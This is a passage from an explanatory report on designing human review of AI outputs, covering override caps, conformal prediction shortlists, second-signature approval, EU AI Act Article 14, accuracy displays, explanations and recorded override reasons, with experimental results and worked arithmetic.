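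The guidance was well targeted, because it depended on whether there was a promotion. But students who had started to adjust a forecast in an ordinary or rumour month went against the advice over 77% of the time, and students followed the advice to adjust for a promotion in only 48% of cases. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may have resented having a decision challenged after they had made it, and that a terse warning was less persuasive than a colourful rumour. They recommend testing advice given before the person decides. In an earlier experiment by Goodwin, requiring forecasters to give a reason for adjusting was more successful at reducing unnecessary changes.

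The students also rated the restricted system as more acceptable to company forecasters than the guidance system (3.35 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), although the restricted system gave worse forecasts. Asking users which limit they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

Some of these results depend on how error is measured. Against actual demand, which includes the noise, the restriction group's error was 25.4%, close to the control group's 25.1%, while the guidance group's was 22.4%. The restriction therefore clearly increased error on the first measure but made little difference on the second, and guidance may have helped more than the first measure suggests. The students were not paid for accuracy, and they learned the size of the limit only when the system refused a change. Professionals who knew the rule in advance might behave differently, though they might also find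 ways around it sooner.

### Capping large changes

A cap limits the damage any one override can do, and it may also make people more willing to use an AI. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict US high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and most had to choose whether to base it on a statistical model's predictions or on their own. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

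In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, while 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. A later study with 816 people found that the size of the cap hardly affected this choice. The model was chosen by 47% of people when no changes were possible, and by 71%, 71% and 68% with caps of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People used only part of the allowance, changing predictions by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the three caps.

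Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found much the same with 157 students in Germany who forecast share prices. The share who chose the algorithm was 44% when they could not change its forecasts and 69% when they could change them by up to €5. It was only 58% when they could instead influence one of the algorithm's inputs.

For an organisation that already requires its staff to use an AI, accuracy matters more than uptake. Caps also led to better accuracy than the alternatives Dietvorst and colleagues tried. In their second study, about airline passengers, some people could change only 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, but by any amount. They readily chose the model, but were no more accurate overall than people who could not change it at all. In the fourth study, people who chose to adjust the maths predictions by up to 10 percentiles had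 an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust without limit and 18.2 for those who chose the model alone. People picked their own method, so the differences may partly reflect who picked which. But groups randomly offered the capped method also did better than groups offered the unlimited one.

The capped forecasters did about as well as the model, as one would expect from a limit that makes overrides smaller but not more selective. Allowing people to adjust the model may have a more important indirect benefit, which is that they rely on it more later. In the fourth study, 30% of those who had been free to adjust the model in the first half relied on it completely in the second half, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to adjust it.

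All these participants had the same information as the model, or less. A cap is much harder to justify when reviewers have private information. Suppose an AI forecasts 100 units and a manager wants 140. The manager is right with probability r, in which case sales will be 140, and otherwise they will be 100. If a cap allows a change of only k units, the expected error is:

r × (40 − k) + (1 − r) × k = 40r + (1 − 2r) × k

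If the manager is right less than half the time (r < 1/2), each extra unit of freedom increases the expected error, so the best cap is zero. If r is above one half, it is best to have no cap. An intermediate cap never has a lower average error than both extremes, but it makes more sense when large errors do disproportionate harm. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best change is 40 × r units, so a manager who is right a quarter of the time should move the forecast by 10 units.

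Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't. They suggest that limiting the number of changes rather than their size may work better in such settings, because people could save their changes for the cases that need them. This depends on people being able to recognize those cases.

Letting people adjust recommendations may not make decisions more accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 students in Zurich to predict maths scores, using recommendations from either a statistical model or other people. The two sources were about equally accurate. When students had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time, and being allowed to adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points. But their adjustments made the final predictions less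 accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for recommendations from the model. Students were also less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and made smaller changes when they did, according to the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*. This is more worrying than the loss of accuracy, because people are usually there to catch large errors. A cap on adjustments would not fix the problem, because people must notice an error before they can correct it.

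### Narrowing the choice to a shortlist

When a decision has several possible answers, the system can give the reviewer a shortlist that varies with the AI's confidence. Researchers call the shortlist a prediction set and usually build it with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Take held-out cases and note the probability that the AI gave to the right answer in each.
2. Choose how often the shortlist should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time. This is the coverage.
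3. Find the cutoff that 90% of the noted probabilities reach or exceed.
4. For each new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff. The reviewer has to choose from this list.

Suppose the cutoff is 20%, and the AI gives a blurry photograph a 50% chance of showing a dog, 30% a cat, 15% a bear and 5% something else. The shortlist is "dog" and "cat". If the animal is a cat, the AI alone would have been wrong, but the reviewer can still get it right and can't answer "bear" by mistake. If the animal is a bear, the reviewer can't give the right answer. For a clear photograph with a 95% chance of showing a dog, the shortlist contains only "dog", so the reviewer has no choice to make.

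The reviewer therefore has more freedom when the AI is less certain. In a yes-or-no decision, a shortlist contains either one answer or both, so this method amounts to an intervention threshold. It differs from a threshold only when there are at least three possible answers.

With a compulsory shortlist, overall accuracy is the coverage (the share of lists that contain the right answer) multiplied by how often the reviewer picks the right answer when it is on the list. If an AI is right 85% of the time and its shortlists have 95% coverage, the reviewer must choose correctly from more than 89.5% of the lists that contain the right answer to beat the AI. A reviewer who chooses correctly from 92% of them brings overall accuracy to 87.4%. Higher coverage requires longer lists, which are harder to choose from, so finding the best setting requires testing.

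Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgements about distorted photographs in 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the AI 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the AI's shortlist, while others could also choose "Other". The compulsory shortlist gave higher accuracy at every setting that performed reasonably well, even though the "Other" option allowed participants to rescue cases in which the list was wrong.

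When people could choose "Other", they found the right answer outside a list that lacked it less often than they missed it on a list that contained it. Some of those misses may have come from choosing the wrong entry on the list, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much harm came from leaving it. Still, the overall result is strong evidence that these participants were poor at judging when to choose "Other".

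*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to a series of actions. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares whose scores were within a set gap of the highest score. For example, if three squares scored 1.00, 0.95 and 0.70 and the gap was 0.10, players could choose either of the first two. A gap of 0 leaves only the AI's top choice, and a gap of 1 allows any burning square. The system also added a little randomness to the scores.

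The best gap was around 0.1. With it, players did 29.65% better than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI alone, measured by how many squares caught fire and how soon. Straitouri and colleagues published the same results at a conference in May 2026. The gain over the AI is small and may be overstated, because it is for the best of many settings, chosen after seeing the scores, although several neighbouring settings also beat the AI. Players still improved on the AI's results even though it was much better at the game than they were, perhaps because they chose only between moves it already rated highly, where a mistake does little harm.

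The extreme settings reproduce the AI alone and the person alone, so the best setting can't be worse than either on average, provided the organisation has enough data to find it. The fire experiment needed 16,000 games and cost £5,280. Testing with doctors or loan officers would cost far more.

Shortlists also lead people to get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone, and average accuracy doesn't show these errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) counted them in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. In their experiments, every shortlist that excluded anything caused some of these errors, and the settings with the highest accuracy caused them in more than 1% of all cases.

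Before introducing a shortlist, an organisation can estimate how often it would lead people to get a case wrong that they would have got right alone. This requires a sample of decisions that people made without help, along with the right answers. If people got 760 of 1,000 cases right, and the planned shortlists would have left out the right answer in 20 of those 760, the estimated loss is 20 cases, or 2% of the total. This assumes that a shortlist containing the right answer never turns a correct choice into a wrong one, which seems reasonable but can't be checked directly. A weaker assumption can be checked, but it gives only a range, often a wide one. If the loss is too high, the organisation can lengthen the lists and accept somewhat lower accuracy.

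Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of prediction sets for human decisions is still unclear, because it is hard to relate a coverage guarantee to what decision-makers want and how they choose. Coverage is an average, so a set with 95% coverage overall may contain the right answer 99% of the time in easy cases but 70% of the time in rare ones, where reviewers are needed most. The photograph and fire experiments also used members of the public with no special knowledge. A child-welfare worker who has heard a call may have good reason to choose an option the AI rates as very unlikely, and a compulsory shortlist would prevent that choice.

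### Requiring a second signature

Caps require a numerical output, and shortlists require a fixed set of possible answers. A report written by a language model has neither, but an organisation can still require a colleague to approve any important changes the reviewer makes to it.

Whether this helps depends on how well the colleague tells good overrides from bad ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 100 overrides were harmful and 50 were helpful. If a colleague approves 40% of the harmful overrides and 80% of the helpful ones, 40 of each remain and accuracy returns to 90%, the same as the AI alone. Because harmful overrides were twice as common, the colleague has to approve helpful ones at more than twice the rate of harmful ones for the team to beat the AI. A colleague who approves nearly everything adds little except delay, and this can easily happen, as it did with the testers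 who clicked through Claude Code's permission prompts. A colleague with the same training and information as the reviewer may also make the same mistakes.

Requiring a second signature also makes overriding more trouble, which could deter good overrides as well as bad ones. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline required a supervisor's approval only for closing a case that the tool rated as high risk. This did not stop workers from departing from faulty scores, but it may have made them too ready to investigate when a faulty score wrongly triggered the requirement. Requiring approval in only one direction is sensible when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

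### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law restricts how tightly an organisation can limit some reviewers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, but ordinary sales forecasting is not listed as high-risk.

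The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Organisations should check the current text of the Act for their system's date.

On a plain reading, a cap or compulsory shortlist with no way out would conflict with Article 14, because a reviewer who believed the right answer lay outside the limit could not give it. A warning that the reviewer can dismiss would not conflict. Requiring a second signature is harder to judge, since the organisation can still override the output but the individual reviewer can't do so alone. With some exceptions, the Act itself requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric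 identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. That rule is meant to prevent people from accepting the AI's output too readily, rather than to prevent harmful overrides.

A high-risk system can still use a limit as the default if reviewers have a clear way to go beyond it, such as an "Other" option or a button that rejects the AI's output. The photograph experiment suggests that allowing this may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it also lets the organisation check how often reviewers were right when they went beyond the limit. If they were usually right, the limit is too tight.

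## Showing reviewers how accurate the AI has been

An accuracy display shows reviewers the AI's past results while they decide, in the hope that they will override it less when it is probably right. Unlike caps, shortlists and second signatures, it does not restrict what reviewers may do. Designers can choose from at least five figures to display, which measure different things.

| Figure | Question it answers |
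|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | How often is the AI right across all its cases? |
| Accuracy on similar cases | How often is it right on cases of this type? |
| Confidence in this case | How likely is this particular output to be right? |
| The reviewer's own record | How often is this reviewer right without the AI? |
| Record of past disagreements | When the reviewer and the AI gave different answers, how often was the AI right? |

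A reviewer who is about to override the AI has reached a different answer from it, and only the last figure is limited to such disagreements. Overall accuracy also includes cases where the two agree and there is nothing to override.

### Who is right when the reviewer and the AI disagree

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time. The decision has two possible answers, and the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the reviewer gets wrong. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

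- The AI is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases.
- The AI is wrong and the reviewer right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases.

The reviewer and the AI therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 69% of those (18 out of 26). A reviewer who overrode the AI at every disagreement would be right in 31% of those overrides and would bring accuracy down to 80%, the same as working alone.

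Someone who sees only the 90% may conclude that nine in ten of their overrides would be wrong, when the true figure is about seven in ten. The difference matters if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the error a helpful override prevents is four times as bad as the error a harmful one creates. The break-even precision is then 20%, so overriding is worthwhile at a precision of 31% but would not be at 10%.

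The AI's and the reviewer's errors are rarely independent, because a blurred image or an ambiguous document is hard for both. This doesn't change the AI's lead of 10 percentage points. Cases that both get right count equally towards both accuracies, so the share of cases that only the AI gets right is always 10 percentage points larger than the share that only the reviewer gets right. When they share more errors, they disagree less often, so the same lead makes up a larger part of their disagreements.

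| Cases both get wrong | Cases on which they disagree | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 67% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% |
| 10% (all the AI's errors) | 10% | 100% |

The same effect appears in real data. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The published counts imply that the AI was right 77.5% of the time and people alone 64.6%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 8% of questions, but both were wrong on 13%. When exactly one was right, it was the AI 70% of the time, compared with 65% if errors had been independent.

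Private information has a different effect. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 cases the reviewer has information the AI lacks. In those 100, the AI is right 60 times and the reviewer 95 times. In the other 900, the AI is right 840 times and the reviewer 705 times. Overall accuracy is still 90% for the AI and 80% for the reviewer, and their errors are independent within each group.

| | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree |
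|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has private information (100 cases) | 41 | 7% |
| Reviewer has none (900 cases) | 229 | 79% |
| All cases | 270 | 69% |

A display showing 69% would discourage some of the reviewer's best overrides. If the reviewer overrode only when they disagreed and had private information, accuracy would rise from 90% to 93.5%. A better display would show the AI's record separately for cases where the reviewer had private information and cases where they didn't, which is possible if the log includes this.

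If an organisation has no record of disagreements, it can estimate the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement by dividing the AI's overall odds of being right by the reviewer's. In the first example, that gives 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, or a 69% chance. The AI's confidence in a case can replace its overall accuracy. Against the same reviewer, an AI that is 97% confident would be right in 89% of disagreements, and one that is 60% confident would be right in only 27%. This method works only if the decision has two options, the AI's confidence is calibrated, and the AI and reviewer make errors independently. Using the AI's confidence also requires knowing the reviewer's accuracy on cases at that level of confidence, as setting an intervention threshold does.

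A complete record of disagreements requires reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output. If they see the output first, the log contains only their overrides. Override precision is still useful to show, but it leaves out cases where the reviewer doubted the output and accepted it anyway. Asking reviewers to answer first on a small random sample of cases would fill that gap. When there are more than two possible answers, the display also needs to show how often the reviewer and the AI were both wrong.

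### What people do with an accuracy figure

Three experiments at the University of New South Wales tested whether people can use an algorithm selectively when they know its accuracy. Psychology students judged whether mammograms showed cancer, or which way a field of dots was moving. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time. The researchers chose some images that were easy enough for students to usually beat the algorithm, and others so hard that students did little better than guessing.

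The first experiment had a mammogram version and a dots version, and both showed students the algorithm's advice automatically. Students were right on about 90% of the easy images, so they must have ignored much of the wrong advice. On the hard images, the advice raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 for dots, but only to about 60%. They would have reached 70% by always following it.

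In the second experiment, 162 students had to request the advice and wait one second for it. Depending on their training, they requested it on 30% to 40% of the hard images but only 8% of the easy ones. The third experiment added a comparison, showing 65 students their own accuracy and the algorithm's after each block of images, separately for easy and hard images. One group also learned that using the algorithm on every hard image would give them 70% accuracy on those images. That group requested the advice on 56% of hard images and the other group on 47%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

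The students' pattern was sensible. Working alone, they were right about 95% of the time on easy images and about 53% of the time on hard ones, while the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both. If their errors and the algorithm's were independent, the algorithm would be right in only 11% of disagreements on easy images but 67% on hard ones. To decide when to use the algorithm, the students therefore had to know their own accuracy on each kind of image as well as the algorithm's.

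The experiments can't show how much the accuracy figure contributed, since every student had it. Students who saw the algorithm make several early mistakes still used it on hard images, perhaps because the figure had led them to expect some mistakes. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The students could also easily tell which images were hard, whereas a reviewer checking a fluent report may not know which parts they are bad at judging.

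Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, varied how accurate an algorithm was and what people knew about their own accuracy. They had 288 students at Osaka University use one-year charts of share prices to forecast each price 30 days later. All the students knew the algorithm's average error, which was 4.9% for a good algorithm and 18.4% for a bad one. Some went straight to the main task, while others first made ten practice forecasts and then saw either just their own errors, which averaged about 8%, or both their own errors and the algorithm's.

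In the main task, students made a forecast, saw the algorithm's forecast, and then submitted a final one. In one version they had to pick one of the two forecasts, and in the other they could enter any number. The table shows how far they moved toward the algorithm's forecast on average, where 0 means keeping their own and 1 means adopting the algorithm's.

| Practice results students saw | Good algorithm, pick one | Good algorithm, any number | Bad algorithm, pick one | Bad algorithm, any number |
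|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Their own | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Their own and the algorithm's | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students who could enter any number moved their answers about halfway towards the algorithm's, whether they saw the good algorithm or the bad one, even though the bad one's average error was nearly four times as large. An error of 18.4% is hard to judge for someone who doesn't know whether their own is 8% or 30%. Once students knew their own error, they distinguished between the two algorithms much better.

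But learning their own error also made students rely less on the good algorithm, even though they had just found out that it was more accurate than they were. The fall from 0.62 to 0.48 was statistically significant, while the fall from 0.52 to 0.44 was not. Tse and colleagues think that students without practice expected to do worse than they would have, so the good news that their error was only 8% outweighed the algorithm's lower error of 4.9%.

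Relying less on the good algorithm did not make the final forecasts significantly worse, but relying on the bad one was more harmful. Among students who had seen only their own practice results and had to pick one forecast, the average error rose from 6.6% before they saw the bad algorithm's forecasts to 7.8% afterwards. They still used the algorithm about a fifth of the time, even though they knew it was much worse than they were.

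The effect of an accuracy figure may also depend on whether people expect to justify their decision. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online workers to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others were reporting its value on a loan application. Each then received a second estimate, 6% below their own, from either an algorithm or a human estate agent. Half also learned that 90% of the algorithm's or agent's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price.

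Among people deciding whether to sell, the 90% accuracy figure raised the weight they gave to the algorithm's estimate from 0.53 to 0.65, where 1 means adopting it completely. Among people reporting to a lender, the weight was 0.72 without the figure and 0.70 with it, but the same figure raised the weight they gave to the human agent's estimate from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of errors, and forgive them less readily in an algorithm than in a human. The people reporting to a lender may also have already trusted the algorithm about as much as they were going to.

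The evidence that the figure affected the two algorithm groups differently is fairly weak (p = 0.06 on a one-sided test), and the participants were not accountants. The house had no known true value, so the experiment measured reliance, not accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a high accuracy figure may change little when reviewers answer to a court, a regulator or a patient. The exact number may not matter much either. In a pilot study, people gave about the same weight to an adviser who was right 99% of the time as to one who was right 90% of the time.

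In the diabetes experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 18 people a chart of their own performance and the AI's over time. The chart made them engage more with the AI's answers, but their gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). The paper's abstract nevertheless lists the chart among the aids that significantly improved performance. Another 18 people saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and their accuracy did improve significantly. With such small groups, this isn't good evidence that showing the AI's confidence works better than showing a chart.

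### When a figure lowers reliance

These experiments suggest that people respond to the gap they perceive between the AI's accuracy and their own. An accuracy display will probably lower reliance on the AI if it makes that gap look smaller than the reviewer had assumed, even if the accuracy shown for the AI is high.

If a display gives the AI's accuracy as 90% and the reviewer's as 80%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 69% of disagreements. How this changes overrides depends on what the reviewer believed before. A reviewer who thought the AI was right 80% of the time and they were right 90% of the time should now override less, because those beliefs imply that the AI is right in only 31% of disagreements. A reviewer who assumed 98% for the AI and 70% for themselves may override more, because those figures imply 95%.

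Before the display goes live, an organisation can ask reviewers to guess their own accuracy and the AI's. If they overestimate the AI, an accuracy display is unlikely to reduce overrides. Reviewers who overrate themselves, like the fact-checkers described earlier, need to see their own record, while those who underrate the AI, like the radiologists, need to see its accuracy.

Lower reliance is sometimes the right result. The Osaka students needed to rely less on the bad algorithm, and the Australian students were right to ignore the advice on easy images.

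The gain from correcting beliefs about the AI may be modest. Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ* describes research that MIT announced on 30 November 2026, based on people's answers to physics, maths and moral questions. AI help improved accuracy overall, and adjusting people's trust to match the AI's ability was associated with a further gain of 2.6 percentage points. Showing people an accuracy figure also doesn't stop them from counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

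### Explanations and other support

Many systems show reviewers an explanation at the point of decision, with or without an accuracy figure. An explanation gives reasons for a particular output but doesn't show how often outputs with such reasons are right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, concludes that explanations have often failed to help people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and have sometimes made them worse at doing so.

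Explanations can prompt people to override an AI without making the overrides more accurate. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) used an AI that read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw which words had influenced the prediction and could override it. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job, such as "research". Participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A prediction can be right even when the highlighted words look like bad reasons for it.

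Written rationales can make people agree with an AI more often. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a competition for ideas in global health. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and GPT-4's written rationale. On criteria that call for personal judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference, perhaps because evaluators could check the facts.

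The extra agreement did not improve the decisions. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but that rationales did not improve quality over bare recommendations. They also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Newer accounts of the study are even less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than bare ones. Okoone reports in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* that bare recommendations brought evaluators closer to a panel of four experts, but that adding the rationale removed this improvement.

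A persuasive rationale can discourage helpful overrides as easily as harmful ones, so an organisation with too many overrides may mistake a lower override rate for success. The effect of a rationale depends partly on how people read it. When GPT-4 failed an entry on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override the decision, especially if they had a rationale to examine.

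People may catch more of an AI's errors when they see its probability of being right than when they see a fluent explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus in which people caught 37.5% of errors with the probability and 16.2% with an explanation. The differences between the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers first presented the work as evidence of a "persuasion paradox", but in their August 2026 revision they conclude only that no kind of support works best everywhere.

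Knowing less about how an algorithm works can make people more willing to follow it. Brown reports that Kellogg and co-researchers found that staff at a large fashion company accepted advice more often from an algorithm they could not interpret than from one they could. People may also avoid an explanation they expect to dislike. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Chan in which participants used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. They tended to avoid examining the AI's reasons when these caused moral discomfort. An accuracy figure should therefore be visible by default, because the reviewers who most need it may not click to see it.

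Showing reviewers a little carefully chosen information seems to work better than showing them everything. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI that was 76% accurate on the first task and 62% on the second. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact in the case might support the recommendation. Showing people these analyses, one by one or all together, did not significantly improve their accuracy. Li and colleagues then selected the analyses most likely to lead to a correct decision, using data on how earlier participants had reacted. Showing only these improved accuracy and reduced over-acceptance of the AI's recommendations.

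Support can also depend on how much the reviewer trusts the AI at that moment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had members of the public answer science questions and doctors diagnose cases. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, then learned the right answer. After each of 30 cases, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was low, doctors whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise.

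Srinivasan and Thomason then showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when trust was 4 or below. At those moments, people rejected right answers 13% to 31% less often, depending on the task and the AI, and accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. Showing the explanation every time made doctors less accurate. When trust was above 8, showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong made them accept wrong answers 10% to 23% less often. A forced ten-second pause at that level of trust also helped in a separate test on science questions. Showing a message that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low did not help.

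The AI's confidence in each case was on screen throughout, so these gains were in addition to any benefit from showing it. They are harder to get in practice, because the system needs a measure of how much the reviewer trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer this accurately enough from behaviour, and few reviewers will rate their trust after every case. Participants also learned immediately whether they had been right, which many reviewers don't.

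### Over-acceptance, weak subgroups and old figures

An accuracy display can lead reviewers to accept too many of the AI's outputs. Overall accuracy is the same on every screen, so showing it can persuade reviewers to override less but doesn't help them decide which outputs to override. It may therefore reduce overrides evenly, much as in the earlier 1,000-case example, and reviewers would then at best do as well as the AI alone. Figures that change from case to case are more likely to make overrides more selective.

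People readily accept an AI's answer when they have no firm view of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions or declined to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped declining, even when it simply appeared on screen. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the problem but did not remove it. The experiments did not test accuracy figures, but a "90% accurate" label next to such advice seems unlikely to make people more careful.

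An overall accuracy figure can also hide types of case on which the AI is weak. Suppose an AI is 90% accurate overall but only 63% accurate on a rare type of claim, while the reviewer is 80% accurate on both. If their errors are independent, the reviewer would be right in 70% of disagreements about the rare claims. A display showing only the 90% figure would discourage reviewers from overriding the AI on those claims, where the organisation needs them to.

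Showing separate accuracy figures for each type of case solves this problem, but the figures are unstable for types with few cases. There are even fewer disagreements than cases, so if reviewers disagree with the AI in 26% of cases, it takes about 40 cases to produce ten disagreements.

| Disagreements on record | AI right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 (70%) | about 40% to 89% |
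| 30 | 21 (70%) | about 52% to 83% |
| 300 | 210 (70%) | about 65% to 75% |

If the record covers only ten disagreements, the AI's true rate of being right in such cases could be well under half or nearly nine in ten. Reviewers may still act on so short a record. In the Osaka experiment, the bad algorithm had an average error of 18.4% on a large test set but, by chance, only 10.1% on the ten practice shares. Students who saw those ten results relied on the algorithm more than students who saw only their own results (0.28 against 0.20 when they had to pick one forecast). The first group also saw the algorithm's errors next to their own, which may explain part of the difference.

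Organisations can pool the records of several reviewers, use a few broad types of case and show counts ("7 of 10") instead of percentages. They can also adjust the figures for small groups towards the overall figure. Suppose the AI was right in 69% of all disagreements but in only 3 of 10 on one type of claim. Giving the overall figure the weight of 20 extra disagreements produces an estimate of (3 + 13.8) / 30, or 56%, for that type. The right weight depends on how much the AI's accuracy really varies between types. If reviewers have good reason to think the AI is weak on a type of case, it is safer to show no figure for it until there is enough data.

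The displayed figure can also go out of date. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and the reviewer's stays at 80%, the AI's share of correct answers in disagreements falls from 69% to 37%, assuming independent errors. A display that still shows 69% then encourages reviewers to defer to the AI when they are more likely to be right. Reviewers already have difficulty noticing that an AI has got worse, and an outdated figure could make this harder.

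The display should state which period and which version of the AI its figures cover. A long period gives more data but is slow to reflect changes in accuracy, and the old record no longer applies when a new model replaces the old one. If the display leads reviewers to override less, there are also fewer overrides to check, so new evidence accumulates more slowly. The organisation then has to keep the figures current by checking a random sample of all outputs, including those that reviewers accepted.

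## Requiring a recorded reason for an override

Under a reason requirement, a reviewer's override of the AI takes effect only once they have recorded why they made it. Reviewers can still override anything, so this requirement is easier to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU AI Act than a cap or a compulsory shortlist. The main danger is that reviewers will let errors through to avoid writing a reason.

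### What a reason requirement changes

Writing a reason takes effort, while accepting an output usually takes one click, so some reviewers will accept outputs they would otherwise have changed. Requiring them to type a random code would also discourage overrides, so effort deters bad overrides more than good ones only if reviewers are more willing to make it for the good ones.

Having to write down a reason can also make reviewers reconsider. A forecaster about to raise the AI's forecast from 600 units to 650 may notice that their only reason is a feeling that 600 looks low. This should remove groundless overrides and leave the rest. But the reviewer has already decided when the form appears, and may just look for a justification.

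Recording a reason makes reviewers answerable for an override if a manager or a court might read it. They may then check more carefully before overriding, but they may also drop a sound override that would be hard to defend in writing, such as one based on a caller's tone of voice.

Recorded reasons can also show that the AI lacks an important fact, receives faulty inputs or follows an outdated policy. An organisation can fix these problems even if reviewers override the AI as often as before.

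An organisation should decide which of these effects it wants. Reviewers will feel answerable only if somebody reads their reasons, and the reasons are useful as data only if they are true. If the organisation just wants people to pause before overriding, a confirmation question takes less effort.

### Which overrides the extra step removes

Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error cost the same, and count that cost as 1. If a reviewer believes that an override has a probability s of being right, they expect to gain s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, by making it. If recording a reason costs them k on the same scale, they will override only when 2s − 1 > k, which means:

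s > (1 + k) / 2

Let k be the burden of recording a reason divided by the harm of an error, both as the reviewer feels them. Without the requirement, k is zero and the reviewer overrides whenever they feel more than 50% sure. If k is 0.4, they need to be more than 70% sure. Someone with 200 cases left in a shift may find writing one sentence a real burden, and may care less about an error than the customer who suffers from it.

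The requirement therefore removes the overrides that reviewers are least sure about. The better reviewers can tell which of their overrides are harmful, the more of the removed overrides will be harmful ones. In the earlier 1,000-case example, reviewers made 100 harmful overrides and 50 helpful ones, and accuracy fell from the AI's 90% to 85%. The table shows what could happen if the requirement removed every override in which the reviewer's confidence was 70% or less.

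| Reviewers' confidence | Harmful overrides removed | Helpful overrides removed | Override precision afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for helpful overrides | 70 | 10 | 57% | 91% |
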